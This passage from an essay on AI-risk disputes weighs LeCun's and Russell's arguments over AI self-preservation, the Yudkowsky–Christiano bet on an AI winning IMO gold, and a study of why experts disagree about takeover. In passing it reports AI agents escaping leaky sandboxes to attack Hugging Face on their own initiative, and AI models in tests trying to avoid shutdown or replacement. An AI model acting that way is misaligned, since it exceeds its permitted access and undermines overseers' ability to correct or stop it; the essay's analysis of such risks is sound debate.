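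LeCun has not changed his conclusion since the 2023 Munk Debate, where he said people would keep AI under control. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is still unworried.

LeCun has also put more weight on the argument that language models are very limited and will not lead to human-like intelligence. He made it to an audience in Paris in September, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). If he is right, language models might be harmless even if Russell is right about self-preservation, because having a reason to take over doesn't make a system dangerous if it can't do so. But the argument doesn't apply to other kinds of AI, including the ones LeCun hopes will become more intelligent.

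In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports LeCun's view that the agents did what they were designed to do and that OpenAI had failed to isolate them properly. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, writes that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments where developers run software they don't yet trust.

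LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his explanation is compatible with Russell's argument that a machine can do harm by pursuing the goal it was given. It also somewhat weakens his own argument about safeguards, because a leading developer had built one that failed. But LeCun never said there would be no accidents. He expected people to correct mistakes before they became catastrophic, and one incident that humanity easily survived doesn't refute that.

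In some later tests, AI models have tried to avoid being shut down or replaced. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* attributes this behaviour to patterns in their training data and poor instruction-following. Participants in a discussion on Human Progress disagree about whether such behaviour is dangerous if it does not come from a stable drive to survive.

Neither LeCun nor Russell conceded, and LeCun was still repeating his view in October 2026, so there is no closure. An ideal agnostic should accept Russell's narrow point, since it follows from how he set up the example. They could remain agnostic about a takeover, because neither side showed how often developers will leave out an important safeguard, or how often they will notice the omission in time. The evidence is likewise sufficient to refute the general claim about survival drives, but not to establish the size of the risk.

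### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about how suddenly AI would progress. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their views implied different forecasts, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

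*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would also mean losing more credit if he was wrong, and later treated his forecast as exactly 16 per cent. Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth.

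The wording still left room for dispute. Yudkowsky had referred to an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest in July. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, Christiano wrote that he would have put the probability at 10 per cent if an AI had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. He added that in judging a result he would give no partial credit and would allow the AI four and a half hours for each day's problems. The AI could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.

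In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for gold. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that Google's system worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. Willison notes, in a blog post with the same title as Google's announcement, that both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so the results do not count against Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. The two interpretations of the deadline gave the same answer because the gold came in July. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold question resolved to yes.

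The result favours Yudkowsky only slightly. How strongly a result favours one forecaster over another is measured by dividing the probability that the first gave to what happened by the probability that the second gave.

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | About 1.1 in favour of Christiano |

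Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now put the odds at 2 to 1 that Yudkowsky is the better guide to questions like this, a probability of 67 per cent. Christiano had promised Yudkowsky this update in advance, as "1 bit of epistemic credit", where one bit is a factor of 2. Yudkowsky would have to win seven independent bets of this kind to raise the odds above 100 to 1. Before the result, the same person would have given an AI a 12 per cent chance of winning gold, and so an 88 per cent chance that they would learn almost nothing from the bet.

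Even a factor of 2 may be too much. One reader suggested something nearer 1.05, because neither man had spent long on the forecast, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change much. Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving, and he expected most people in deep learning to side with Yudkowsky. Their forecasts tested a hunch about one field as much as a theory of AI progress. Yudkowsky himself had given a gold medal only a 16 per cent chance.

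Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his other views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30 to 50 per cent. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. Most people would revise their views less after losing a bet at such long odds, but he would still have considered a hard takeoff no more likely than not.

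The bet is settled in all four senses. Christiano conceded, a neutral listener could check the result against the terms, the argument over who had won ended, and the evidence was sufficient. The disagreement that led to the bet is settled in none. According to Christiano, he and Yudkowsky had looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky had named several developments that he thought Christiano's view made more likely than his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and spending of $10 trillion on training a single AI model. But nobody could score those forecasts for many years.

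### Why the larger disputes stay open

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where people's arguments about AI risk diverge. They used several language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers. The models sorted premises into five types (facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, value judgements and definitions) and supplied premises that speakers had left unstated.

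The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and recorded where the arguments conflicted. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the pair's other disagreements disappeared. The table compares each type's share with the share expected if people disagreed about premises in proportion to how often they used them. It leaves out definitions, which account for the small remainder.

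| Type of premise | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One of the paper's examples is a disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy answers that extinction leaves no second chance. LeCun and Russell had a similar disagreement in 2019 about a mistake at Facebook, which LeCun saw as corrected and Russell saw as a warning.

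The low figure for facts is less surprising given that speakers often mention undisputed facts, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, which raise the expected share. The categories also overlap. The models labelled the question of whether past countermeasures are a good guide to unrecoverable risks as factual, but the two men dispute whether the history applies, not the history itself. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers, so the method has some human validation. Podcast guests may not be typical of AI experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's study also found that the two camps differ mainly in what they expect to happen.

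Evidence can normally resolve disagreements about causes and forecasts, but with an unprecedented catastrophe the most informative result would come too late. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 200 in favour of the first person, but few people, if any, may be left to update. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 99.9/80, or about 1.25, in favour of the second. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence between these two than a single gold medal was between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

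Smaller events can help only if the two sides expect them with different probabilities. Suppose a worried person had given an incident like the attack on Hugging Face a 60 per cent chance by 2026, and a sceptic who expects many fixable accidents had given it 50. The ratio would be only 1.2, so the attack would only slightly favour the worried person's view. It looks like strong evidence to anyone who thinks sceptics ruled out such incidents. Neither side wrote down its probabilities, so nobody can check them. A sceptic who now says he expected such accidents may be right, or may be remembering his view as closer to the outcome than it was.

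Finally, changes in technology can make an old claim hard to apply. When Yudkowsky wrote about wishes, nobody had a language model that could answer ethical questions, so he had no reason to say whether such a model would count as a specification of human values. Barnett had to restate the old claim in new terms before he could test it, and Yudkowsky could reject his version.

### Whether the authors should have revised their claims

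A critic can make a good case for revision without asking anyone to change sides. Readers had used *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for years to explain why alignment is hard, and some took it to mean that people would struggle to tell an AI what they want. By 2023 that was much less of a problem in ordinary cases, and Bensinger had admitted that the improvement in language came earlier than he and Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky's 2024 note corrects a different misunderstanding, and it would have helped readers more if it had also said which difficulties language models had reduced. LeCun and Zador could have made a simpler correction. They wrote that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve, and Russell showed within days that this doesn't rule out self-preservation. Correcting this would not have required giving up LeCun's argument about safeguards, which does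 not depend on it.

The best defence of leaving these claims unrevised is that people should revise only what they actually claimed, and only as far as the evidence requires. Yudkowsky says he was always concerned with what an AI would want, and GPT-4's answers are weak evidence about that. He did respond to other developments. He regarded the success of deep learning as a large step backwards for alignment, because nobody understands how such systems work internally, and the central role of language models as a small step forwards. A notice that mentioned only the good news would have misrepresented his view. He also can't answer everyone. He wrote that whichever argument he responds to, someone says it wasn't the real one, and he wished that people could pay to bid up the arguments they most wanted him to answer.

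LeCun can say that he was writing for the public about killer robots, and that Russell's robot lacks the safeguards any competent engineer would include. If LeCun had published a correction, many readers would have wrongly concluded that he now feared a takeover. No takeover has happened since, which is weak evidence but gives him no reason to change his position.

This defence works for the main claims but not for all the statements that supported them. Neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun has to accept the other side's conclusion, that alignment is easier in Yudkowsky's case and that AI threatens humanity in LeCun's. But LeCun could replace "AI has no survival instinct" with "designers can keep AI from acting to preserve itself", and Yudkowsky could say whether he ever expected specification to be a separate difficulty and, if so, what he thinks now. Christiano made this kind of correction easier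 by writing down beforehand what would count against him. When he lost the bet, he could admit it without saying he had been wrong about everything else.
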